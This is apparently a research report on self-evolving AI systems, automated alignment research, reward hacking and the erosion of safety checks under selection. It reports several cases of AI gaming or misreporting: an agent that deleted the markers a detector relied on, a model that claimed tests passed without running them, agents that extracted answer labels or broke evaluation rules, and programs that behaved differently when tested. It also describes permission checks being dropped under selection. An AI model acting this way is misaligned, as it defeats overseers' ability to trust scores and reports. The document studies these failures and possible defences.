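The last experiment is the closest to a company's models improving one another. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Petri was an independent test in the main experiments because nobody used it to select methods. In this experiment Sonnet 5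 optimised for the Petri score, so the 65% is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues describe a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks and agents find promising methods. This works only where someone can write a benchmark, and they concede that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is new or rare. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Even if no agent sabotages the work, its results could look compelling yet contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. The ten-failure study doesn't refute this, because its researchers deliberately chose problems that public benchmarks can measure.

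### What outsiders can check

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the figures that the company publishes. The heads of six technology companies also signed a voluntary White House accord with President Trump on September 29. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Companies still write their own rules under this arrangement, and the auditor can report when they break them.

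OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude publicly describe how each company wants its models to behave. Outsiders can compare a released model's behavior with the text and complain when they differ. In this report's terms, these documents describe an intended goal, but they do not specify which experiment a research team should continue or which of two candidate models it should keep.

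METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic based part of its case on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

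A deeper review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed on November 5. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, and METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, sample tasks with their grading answers, and records of training compute. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI assistance in research.

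Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is plausible, but readers still cannot check the central estimate. The review also concerned the pace of research, and although the outside reviewers saw some of the measures Anthropic uses internally, they were not asked to judge whether these were the right ones.

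Since the accord, OpenAI has published one of its internal measures, perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It shows how well successive base models predict the next piece of text in a dataset kept out of training. The company has tracked perplexity for years and hesitated to publish it because competitors could learn from it. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and recent models below 0.8. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure despite being almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them must have come from later training, which perplexity doesn't measure, so OpenAI must have used other criteria to choose among versions in those years.

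Disclosures like this remain rare. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. These releases contain more about how much work models do than about how a company decides which results to keep.

### Who should choose

Views on who should control AI differ among companies as well as between companies and governments. In June 2026, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that AI companies would pace the technology safely on their own, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called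 for government regulation, and Trump rejected new rules. Most of this debate is about speed and safeguards. It gives much less attention to what automated research should optimise for, although similar reasons apply there.

The case for letting developers set the direction is that they know more than regulators. Amodei acknowledges, in an essay that accompanied a proposal for legislation, that regulators often lack the information they need to make the right decisions. METR's experience partly supports him. Its view of what might slow Anthropic's research changed several times as it received more detailed information, even though two of the company's best-informed researchers frequently helped it. Developers can also fix a flawed measure quickly, as the AlphaEvolve mathematicians did between runs. An agency with a formal rule-making process could hardly match that speed.

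One argument for involving outside bodies is that people who suffer a harm the company's measures omit may have had no say in choosing those measures. A company that knows its measures well can also draw unsound conclusions from them, as METR's criticism of the February risk report shows. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep the evidence private. Anthropic itself writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer sufficient and that governments need a more substantial role. Mowshowitz would have Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report.

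An outside rule can also fail if it covers one model but leaves the company free to redirect its work. In August, OpenAI placed a self-imposed restriction on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. OpenAI concludes that discussions of pace should also cover where freed computing power goes.

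The argument that companies should set the objective because they know their systems best is strongest for the detailed score, which people who understand the system must constantly repair. It is weaker for pass-or-fail conditions. The hidden benchmark in the ten-failure study contained no instructions on how to train a model, and an outside body could keep a similar hidden test without knowing a company's methods. The company would still have to submit the model it actually uses and act on a failure, and a voluntary accord cannot compel it to do either.

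## Reward hacking: when the score rises and the task is not done

A search that keeps high-scoring versions of a system can end up keeping some that leave the task undone, no matter who writes the objective. How likely this is depends on the score, the range of versions the system can produce, and how many it tries.

### When a proxy is hackable

The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Their setting is reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. The true reward expresses what people want, and the proxy is the reward the system optimises. The two are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ for which

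J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. In a self-evolving system, each version corresponds to a policy, the selection score to the proxy, and the intended goal to the true reward. Usually nobody has written that goal down as a number.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot cleaning a house that has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning each room is truly worth one point, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, this proxy is unhackable because, although it ignores the kitchen, it never gives the worse of two results a higher score. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it gives a clean attic, truly worth one point, a higher score than a clean bedroom and kitchen, worth two.

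The first proxy also fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The coin-tossing robot therefore scores higher on the proxy, although its true reward is half as large.

With almost any proxy, some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Suppose the two rewards never disagree about which of two policies is better, so that one policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Mix these two by tossing a weighted coin at the start, playing the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's value rises evenly from worst to best under either reward, so any other policy matches some mixture on the proxy and some mixture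 on the true reward. If the two mixtures have different values of λ, say 0.6 on the proxy and 0.4 on the true reward, then the mixture with λ = 0.5 is worse than the policy on the proxy but better on the true reward, which contradicts the assumption. The two values of λ must therefore match for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that cannot remember a coin toss made at the start. Over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The result holds even among nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because these sets still contain continuous ranges of probabilities, which is all the proof requires.

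According to a theorem by Skalse and colleagues, every finite set of policies allows some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. A finite set has gaps between its policies, so a proxy can tie two of them without reversing any other pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's condition to require that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these counts, so along a line it can only rise, fall or stay constant, and a proxy cannot tie only some of the policies. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and the benchmark a designer has chosen may not be one.

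In a self-evolving system, the set also keeps growing. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and the population has three robots: one that cleans nothing, one that cleans the bedroom and kitchen, and one that cleans everything. Their scores are 0, 0 and 1 and their true values are 0, 2 and 3, so the proxy ranks no pair in the wrong order. A mutation then produces a robot that cleans only the attic, with a score of 1 and a true value of 1. It outranks the bedroom-and-kitchen robot, which is worth twice as much, so the proxy has become hackable although nobody changed it. Among 80 versions there are 3,160 pairs that a proxy could misorder, and the next version adds 80 more.

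*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this definition is too restrictive, since it rejects every proxy that is not the true reward up to scaling. Skalse and colleagues themselves call it "arguably too strict". It also counts behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value, which a search is unlikely to find. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy also does not always lead to hacking. In earlier experiments that they cite, optimisation led to reward hacking in five of nine settings with hand-made proxies. The theorem therefore implies that almost no score is safe under unlimited search, but it does not give the odds for a particular search.

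### Overestimation and exploitation

The definition treats all misordered pairs alike, whether the score is slightly wrong about many candidates or badly wrong about a few. These two kinds of error have very different effects on a search.

In a simple case with small errors, each candidate's true value comes from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and its score is that value plus an independent error with the same distribution. The search scores 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414, and the highest of 100 normal draws averages 2.508 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.508 × 1.414, or about 3.55. True value and error have the same spread, so each contributes half of that score on average, and the winner's expected true value is about 1.77.

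The score exaggerates the winner's value by a factor of two, but the winner is still good compared with a random candidate, which is worth 0 on average. A search with no errors would have found one worth 2.51. Further search still helps, because with 10,000 candidates the expected true value rises to about 2.72, although the expected score rises to about 5.45. A second test with fresh errors reveals this ordinary overestimation, because the winner's score drops to roughly its true value. Such overestimation may partly explain why the DGM's best Polyglot score dropped on the full benchmark.

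If one candidate in 1,000 contains a large exploit, the chance that N candidates include at least one exploit is 1 − 0.999^N. The exploit adds 10 points to the candidate's score but leaves the task undone, so the candidate's true value is 0. A candidate with an exploit almost always gets the highest score, because even the best of 5,000 candidates without one scores only about 5.2 on average.

| Candidates tried | Chance of meeting an exploit | Winner's expected true value without exploits | Winner's expected true value with exploits |
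| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 8% | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 2.60 | 0.02 |

A longer search gives a better winner when the score has only small errors. If the pool also contains a rare exploit, the same increase in search removes nearly all of the benefit, even as the winning score keeps rising.

The DGM's main runs produced 80 agents each. If one agent in 1,000 contained an exploit, 92% of such runs would contain none. At a rate of 3.7%, 5% of runs would still contain none. Finding no exploits among 80 agents is therefore weak evidence that a run of 5,000 would have none. These figures also assume that exploits occur independently in each agent, but children inherit their parent's code, including any exploit. If the exploit raises the parent's score, the parent is likely to have more children.

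### The agent that deleted the markers

Zhang and colleagues ran into an exploit when they gave the DGM a different objective. With very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any. The researchers asked the DGM to evolve an agent that would stop this.

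Their detector relied on special markers that the agent's code wrote into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. An agent could get up to one point on a task for a log without such imitations. Only then could it get a second point, for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks. Zhang and colleagues thought three were enough because the problem was likely to occur in other tasks if it occurred in one.

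In a run of 150 iterations, Agent 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use, and later versions tried several remedies, such as removing invented tool results from the text when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a partial solution achieved without hacking. Such a filter can keep the rest of the agent from relying on invented results, but it doesn't stop the model from inventing them.

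Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that logged the markers, although its instructions were not to change them. The model then had no markers to copy, so the detector found no imitations even though the underlying problem remained.

The code change replaces the three marker entries with one structured record of the tool's name, input and result, and a comment describes it as a change of format. A reviewer who did not know how the detector worked might well have approved it. The change does not show that the model meant to cheat, and selection does not depend on intent. Agent 114 outscored agent 96 because the detector relied on evidence produced by code that the agent could edit.

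### How often agents game a guarded evaluation

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate of how often reward hacking happens than one conspicuous case can. The researchers gave each coding agent 12 or 24 hours to build another agent that solves problems in mathematics, science, competitive programming, software repair or command-line work. The coding agent could submit drafts for scoring on a development set as it worked, but the final score came from a test set it never saw.

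Lu and colleagues expected the coding agent to try to game its score and built several defences. The agent worked in one sealed container, and the answers were in another. Scoring on the test set required a secret key, which entered the agent's container only after development ended. All model calls went through a relay that enforced a budget, and a program scanned the code for forbidden connections. After each run, an auditing agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and logs to look for cheating.

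The auditor flagged five of the 117 runs (39 combinations of model and task, each run three times), or about 4%. They used different kinds of exploit, and in one ordinary run GPT-5.3-Codex extracted answer labels although nobody had told it to. None of the five runs raised its test score. The 4% is not directly comparable with the 2.4% for Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which includes lucky re-runs.

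To check the auditor, Lu and colleagues needed examples of cheating. When they told the agents to attack the evaluation, the agents almost always refused. The researchers then withheld the credential that the new program needed to call its model, which made honest success very difficult. The agents broke the rules in seven of eight runs. Some models that refuse a request to cheat may therefore still cheat when they have few other ways to score.

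The auditor agreed with a human reviewer on all eight of these runs. The test was small and included only one clean run, so it gives little information about false alarms. It also gives little information about subtle cheating, since Lu and colleagues describe the seven violations as clear. The rate of one run in 25 probably covers only the gaming that this auditor could recognise.

Stronger searches may also find exploits that weaker ones missed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, as a sequel to a 2018 collection on digital evolution by Joel Lehman and colleagues. In one account, an agent playing NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, had to find the Oracle, a character who lives at least four levels down. Researchers trained the agent with a reward model based on a language model's assessments of progress, and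 it succeeded in 40% of attempts, far more often than earlier methods.

The researchers looked at the games and found that the agent had stayed on the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations, and from then on every monster changed its appearance at each step. Sooner or later a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the scoring code checked only the appearance. Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole, and the researchers suspected that their agent found it because it explored more widely. If so, the fact that weaker systems have not exploited a score is poor evidence that stronger ones won't.

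Researchers contributed these stories because they were surprising, so neither collection can show how common such cases are. The collections are more useful for testing remedies, since they record what people tried and what happened next.

### Hiding the evaluator

One remedy is to hide the scoring code from the system. The DGM's agents could not see the functions that checked for invented tool use while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that hacking was more frequent when the agents could see these functions, but give no rates, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Agent 114 still found its exploit with the functions hidden, though its instructions mentioned the markers, which may have been enough of a hint.

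Hiding the code stops an agent from reading it and tailoring a change to it, but a blind search can still keep whatever happens to score well. In an experiment from the 2018 collection, retold by Dharna and colleagues, researchers tried to stop populations of self-copying programs from evolving faster replication. They tested each mutant in a separate environment and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because programs evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received the test environment's inputs and resumed outside it. The programs could do this without access to the researchers' plans or code because the test environment differed detectably from their usual one and selection favoured programs that reacted to the difference.

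Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show that hiding an evaluator also leaves its logical limits in place. They consider an automatic gate that always reaches a decision about whether to replace a program with a proposed successor. Ideally, it would accept every genuine improvement and nothing else. Suppose the current program fails a task. A successor can run the gate on itself and then do the opposite of what the verdict implies:

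1. If the gate accepts the successor, the successor fails the task, so the gate has accepted something that is no improvement.
2. If the gate rejects it, the successor succeeds, so the gate has rejected a genuine improvement.

A standard theorem of computability guarantees that such a self-referring program exists, so no gate of this kind classifies every program correctly. A proposer who cannot see the gate's code cannot write this successor on purpose, but the gate would still be wrong about it. Moser and colleagues conclude that hiding a gate defends against a particular attacker but does not restore the guarantee. The defence also weakens with use, because each acceptance or rejection helps a proposer predict the next.

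This worst-case result sets no limit on how long programs can run, and it does not apply to a gate that uses human input. A real loop with time limits and a finite number of candidates can guarantee improvement, but only in the score it computes within those limits.

### Testing on new tasks

A held-out test uses tasks that played no part in selection, so it catches memorised answers and tricks that work on only a few tasks. It also corrects the ordinary overestimation that comes from selecting high scores, because the luck that raised those scores doesn't carry over to new tasks. The DGM has some held-out results. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. In another run, Zhang and colleagues evolved an agent on only Polyglot's Python tasks, and it did about as well in other languages as an agent evolved on all of them.

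Zhang and colleagues take such results as evidence that the system is not just exploiting quirks in a single benchmark. That is reasonable, since a trick that depends on the layout of Polyglot's exercises is unlikely to help with SWE-bench's repositories. But both benchmarks use automated tests, so a habit of writing code that passes tests without fully solving the problem could raise scores on both.

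New tasks do not help when the fault lies in how the evaluator scores every task. Agent 114 would probably have received another perfect score on three hundred more SWE-bench tasks, because the markers would have been missing from all of them. The redefined list length in AlphaEvolve would likewise exploit the same scoring function on any number of new problems. Catching such exploits requires a different way of measuring success, such as having someone read the logs and check whether the tools really ran.

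A held-out test also loses its value if people use it to choose between runs. If a team runs a search 100 times and presents the run with the best held-out score, that run's expected score exceeds its expected true value, for the same reason as before.

A score can mislead even without exploits if new tasks have the same limits as the old ones. Moser and colleagues construct an example with ten tasks and a time limit. The first version of the program solves all ten tasks, but too slowly, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count but loses the ability to solve another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from ten to five. New tasks under the same time limit would not reveal the loss, but a longer limit would. Moser and colleagues recommend using a short limit in each round and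 occasionally retesting with a longer one. Their example proves that this can happen, but they do not report seeing it in a running system.

### Repairing the score and limiting the search

When people find an exploit, they usually repair the score or the environment and start again. *AI Finds A Way* describes a hide-and-seek experiment in which new exploits appeared after such a repair. Two teams of simulated agents learned to hide and seek among movable walls, boxes and ramps. The first playground had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the area, and the teams then developed the kind of strategies the researchers had hoped for, such as blocking doorways. Later, the seekers used a flaw in the simulated physics to ride on top of a box and get past the hiders' walls, and the hiders used another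 to push ramps out through a corner of the playground.

The boundaries removed one exploit but did nothing about flaws that nobody had yet seen. Suppose a system has ten possible exploits, each present in one candidate in 1,000. The chance that at least one of 80 candidates contains an exploit is 55%. Repairing one exploit lowers the chance to 51%. If one exploit is much more common than the rest, repairing it helps far more, so the first few repairs may bring most of the benefit.

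A proof that a repaired reward is unhackable can also be limited to specific policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a repaired reward is unhackable relative to a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. This gives useful assurance about replacing the first policy with the second, but not about the versions a self-evolving system might produce next, because each version adds new pairs of policies that the proof does not cover.

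When people fix the evaluator in a system with an archive, they also have to retest the stored agents. Otherwise, an agent that used the exploit keeps its old score and may still be chosen as a parent because of it.

Since no repair covers every future version, Skalse and colleagues conclude that people must limit either the set of policies or the optimisation itself. In the DGM's experiment, people could have limited the set by moving the code that writes the markers outside the code that agents could edit, so that Agent 114 could not delete it. The Meta-Agent Challenge took this approach by keeping the answers and scoring code in a separate container. However, AlphaEvolve showed that an answer can exploit scoring code that it cannot alter.

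Limiting the optimisation means stopping earlier. In the example with one exploit per 1,000 candidates, the winner's expected true value peaks at about 1.61, after roughly 130 candidates, and then declines. Someone who knew the exploit rate could stop there. In practice, people learn the rate only by finding exploits, and they can't tell from the score when to stop because it keeps rising.

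## What the objective leaves out and later generations lose

A version can also be selected for doing the task properly even though it lacks something that nobody scored. Suppose a coding agent asks for permission before it deletes files. A benchmark that counts solved tasks gives no credit for asking, and a descendant that doesn't ask may solve slightly more tasks in the time allowed. Its solutions are genuine, so a person who checks them will find nothing wrong.

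In reward hacking, by contrast, the score rises but the task is not done. If the people behind the system also wanted caution, both failures fit Skalse and colleagues' formal definition, since the proxy rises while the true reward falls, but they need different repairs. A more accurate test of task success would have exposed the DGM agent that deleted its markers. Exposing the agent that stopped asking requires a separate test of caution, because that agent really is better at the task.

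### A check that costs 2% of the score

Suppose versions with a permission check score 98, versions without it score 100, and 1% of the population starts without the check. If versions are copied in proportion to their scores, those without the check reach half the population after about 227 generations (ln 99 / ln(100/98)). If the system instead repeatedly draws two versions at random and copies the higher scorer, and scores are measured without error, those without the check make up 47% of the population after six generations and 72% after seven.

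Noisy scores slow the unchecked agent's spread under tournament selection. For agents that solve about half of 60 tasks, a 2% lead is one percentage point, and the unchecked agent wins only about 54% of its tournaments against a checked one. It then takes about 55 generations to reach half the population. Under proportional copying in a large population, a single new version with a 2% lead dies out by chance about 96% of the time. But deleting a check is an easy change, so the loop may produce such versions repeatedly.

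A system can also lose a quality that doesn't lower its score. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of breaking a check that no test covers, the check has only an even chance of surviving 69 rewrites in a row. This kind of loss is called drift. In selection, by contrast, versions without the check spread because they score higher. Comparing the system before and after the loss doesn't show which process caused it. A check restored after drift would probably last for dozens of rewrites, but under selection, versions that drop it start spreading again as soon as they appear.

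### The claim that the error accumulates

Lin and colleagues argue that a flawed meta-objective does more damage than a flaw in one memory or tool. Bad data corrupts particular behaviours, and reward gaming by a single deployed agent is confined to that agent. A flawed meta-objective biases every selection in the same direction, so its effect accumulates over generations. They call the integrity of the meta-objective the "most leveraged control point" in a self-evolving system, because a one-line change to the score affects every descendant.

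They expect safety tools to be among the losses. Validating inputs and verifying permissions take time, so tools that skip these steps are faster and win unless the score counts safety. They argue for this but have not tested it experimentally. The 2% example shows that such a loss can happen, but only by assuming that later versions inherit it, that the pressure never changes direction, and that nothing corrects it.

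### How losses pass to later versions

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) define misevolution as self-evolution that deviates in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful outcomes. They looked for it in agents that change their memory, workflow, model weights or tools.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before evolution and 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The success rate of these requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights had not changed, so the drop in refusals came from the stored text alone.

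The workflow test is closest to the mechanism that Lin and colleagues describe, because it involved selection by a score. The program AFlow searched for better sequences of model calls on a coding benchmark for 20 iterations, and the researchers took the best one. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow generated three answers, followed by a step that tended to select the more detailed one, which could also be the more harmful one. The original workflow was a single step that generated an answer, so it had no separate safety check for the search to remove. Refusals fell as a side effect of a feature that helped with coding.

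In Absolute Zero, one model invents coding tasks and trains itself by solving them. Shao and colleagues ran this training for 200 steps on two Qwen models and tested their responses to harmful requests every ten steps. The models gradually became less safe as their weights changed, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. This looks more like drift than selection against caution.

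For tools, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task was harmless and might lead the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. In the second, carelessly reusing the tool could be dangerous. On average, the eight models tested behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The paper's introduction gives a figure of "over 76%", which Lin and colleagues repeat, but this matches only the result for GPT-4o, the worst of the eight. Lin and colleagues also cite the paper for the claim that selection erodes safety. Its tool tests show that agents write insecure tools, but they had no selection over generations and no earlier state to compare with, so they don't show that agents lost a habit of writing secure ones.

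These experiments support the assumption about inheritance, at least for memory, workflows and weights. They compared each system before and after evolution but didn't vary the objective, so they can't show whether including safety in the score would have prevented the decline.

### When the pressure changes direction

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from a history of their own actions and rewards. It defines an alignment tipping process as a shift from behaviour governed by training to behaviour dominated by immediate feedback, which then tends to reinforce itself.

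In one experiment, agents solved mathematics problems either directly, at a cost of 0.2 units, or with a coding tool, at a cost of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on a simple problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The tool is therefore worth using if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or more than about 42 on a simple one. The agents worked through up to five simple problems before the hard ones.

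One model had earlier been trained with explicit rewards for tool use. With no history, it solved 59.2% of hard problems and used the tool on 57.3%. After five simple problems, those figures fell to 45.2% and 17.2%. The score still rewarded accuracy on hard problems, but the model had recently seen only simple ones. The choice of tasks can thus leave out a quality that the score would have rewarded.

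In a second experiment, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. Otherwise, each colluder lost 20%. Agents who stayed out kept what they had, so colluding pays on average only if it succeeds more than half the time. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion rose over the three rounds, even among models trained against it. When six or eight were needed, collusion fell, often to nearly zero. The same kind of agent drifted towards or away from its training depending on which behaviour the environment rewarded.

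Training also remained effective in a bargaining game where agents were supposed to push a shared value up or down. A model trained to keep to its role rarely violated it over six rounds, while violations rose in the untrained version and in GPT-4.1-mini. So repeated feedback doesn't always erode trained behavior. In all these experiments, the history was in the agents' prompts and no rule selected among versions, so they show drift through experience rather than selection. Varying the collusion threshold changes which behavior is rewarded, which is related to varying a meta-objective but doesn't test one.

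The same training can improve one quality of a model and worsen another. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models before and after self-training with Absolute Zero or with R-Zero, a similar method. It measured how often harmful requests succeeded and how often the model resisted misleading shortcuts suggested by its memory.

| Starting model and method | Harmful requests that succeed, before | After | Shortcuts resisted, before | After |
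| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Absolute Zero | 15.6% | 24.1% | 53.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero | 20.9% | 19.7% | 56.1% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Absolute Zero | 18.2% | 21.1% | 58.5% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Absolute Zero | 13.7% | 15.6% | 73.2% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, R-Zero | 20.1% | 16.0% | 56.1% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Zero | 19.2% | 12.8% | 61.0% | 34.1% |

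After R-Zero, the models were harder to misuse but much easier to mislead. The R-Zero runs started from base models, which had not had the usual instruction tuning and so may have had less of a tendency to refuse in the first place. Even so, optimizing a score that leaves out safety does not affect every aspect of safety in the same way. Lin and colleagues' claim fits best where a quality has a consistent drawback, as the permission check does.

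The loss can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent with a growing memory for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then collapsed. Most of the damage came from one event shortly before the collapse, when the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

### Why failures persist after someone detects them

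If a test exposes the loss, the loop could in principle repair it. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the DGM's) examines why this repair sometimes fails. In its experiments, language models repeatedly edit a small program that must have permission for each protected action. The models try to lower the program's running cost without breaking a full set of safety rules. A complete permission check adds 12 units to the running cost, while a quick look at whether the permission has changed adds one, so the pressure to skip the complete check is much stronger than in the 2% example.

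In one study, the edited programs passed all the initial tests for four generations. The researchers then changed the environment so that withdrawing one permission could invalidate others that depended on it, which the quick check did not detect. Of 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 then acted without authorization. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 Coder did not, although Sonnet's tended to fail at permitted work. The original programs, which made the complete check every time, remained correct. The repeated checks had looked wasteful because none of the initial tests depended on them.

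When new tests covered the change, ordinary editing repaired the unsafe programs within one generation, but they persisted when the system chose programs by their old scores. In 48 runs that used parts of the DGM and of OpenEvolve, another evolutionary coding system, 22 unsafe programs stayed in use through iteration 100, although every affected archive contained a correct alternative. In a matched comparison of 60 edits, rescoring the archive left no unsafe programs on the expanded tests. All 48 programs were fully correct with rescoring, compared with seven under the old scores. On independently written tests, three programs were still unsafe with rescoring, compared with 25 without it.

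A second cause is the rule for what to do when every candidate fails. Many loops keep the current program. Zhang and colleagues compared this with returning to the original program, using the same candidates and tests for both. In 14 cases where every candidate failed, keeping the current program never restored safety, while returning to the original always did.

The version of the code that each edit starts from also affects safety. Of the same 42 unsafe programs, 14 were unsafe after six generations when each edit started from the current code, compared with one when each edit started from the original program. The difference depended on the model doing the editing, and the largest remaining gap was with Qwen3 Coder.

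The same paper comes closest to varying the objective. It instructed editors to aim for either lower cost or clearer code, but both versions required the full safety rules. Its variation in how much of the test suite decided survival is more relevant. In the main study, the ordinary condition used only four of eight test categories at first and all eight from generation 4. On tasks where the program needed a user's consent, 61 of 72 lineages became unsafe at some point, and only 33.3% were safe after 12 generations. With all eight categories from the start, every lineage in the study ended fully correct. The effects of a few generations of incomplete testing therefore lasted long after the tests were complete, partly because the loop kept failed programs and went on editing them.

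The losses lasted where the loop relied on old scores or had no safe version to fall back on, but nothing in these loops made them permanent.

### What it costs to protect an unscored quality

The easiest repairs leave the objective unchanged and recover only part of the lost safety. When Shao and colleagues told their memory-based coding agent to treat past experience as a reference and not as a rule, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Safety training after Absolute Zero raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its rate before Absolute Zero.

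Adding safety to the score changes which versions win. In the 2% example, a bonus of five points for the permission check gives checked versions 103 and unchecked versions 100. But an unchecked version that gains more than three points elsewhere still wins. Scoring a quality for a while may not be enough to preserve it either. The model trained to use the coding tool earned half a point for tool use during training, yet the habit faded once simple problems filled its history. Rewarding safety can also produce too much caution. Zhao and colleagues (2026), cited by Shi and colleagues, found that adding examples of refusal to an agent's experience reduced the decline in safety but made the agent refuse too often.

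If a version must pass a safety test to survive, no task score can make up for failing it. The test doesn't have to be perfect. If versions are copied in proportion to their scores, a fresh test each generation only has to catch more than 2% of unchecked versions to make their share shrink. If versions compete in pairs and the higher score always wins, a rare version with a higher score nearly doubles its share each generation, so the test has to catch more than half. A fixed set of tests gives less protection than either figure suggests, because if it misses a safety loss once, it will probably miss it every time.

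Zhang and colleagues found that this approach can leave room for useful improvement. Full testing from the start kept average savings in running cost above 43%, not counting the cost of the tests. So did a rule that returned to an earlier version that passed the current tests, or paused if none did. In the study with the changed permissions, rechecking archived programs before use increased the number of tests by 23%. That expense is easy to recover for a program that runs many times, but testing can cost more than the optimisation saves if the program runs only briefly. Someone also has to write the safety rules and update them when the environment changes.

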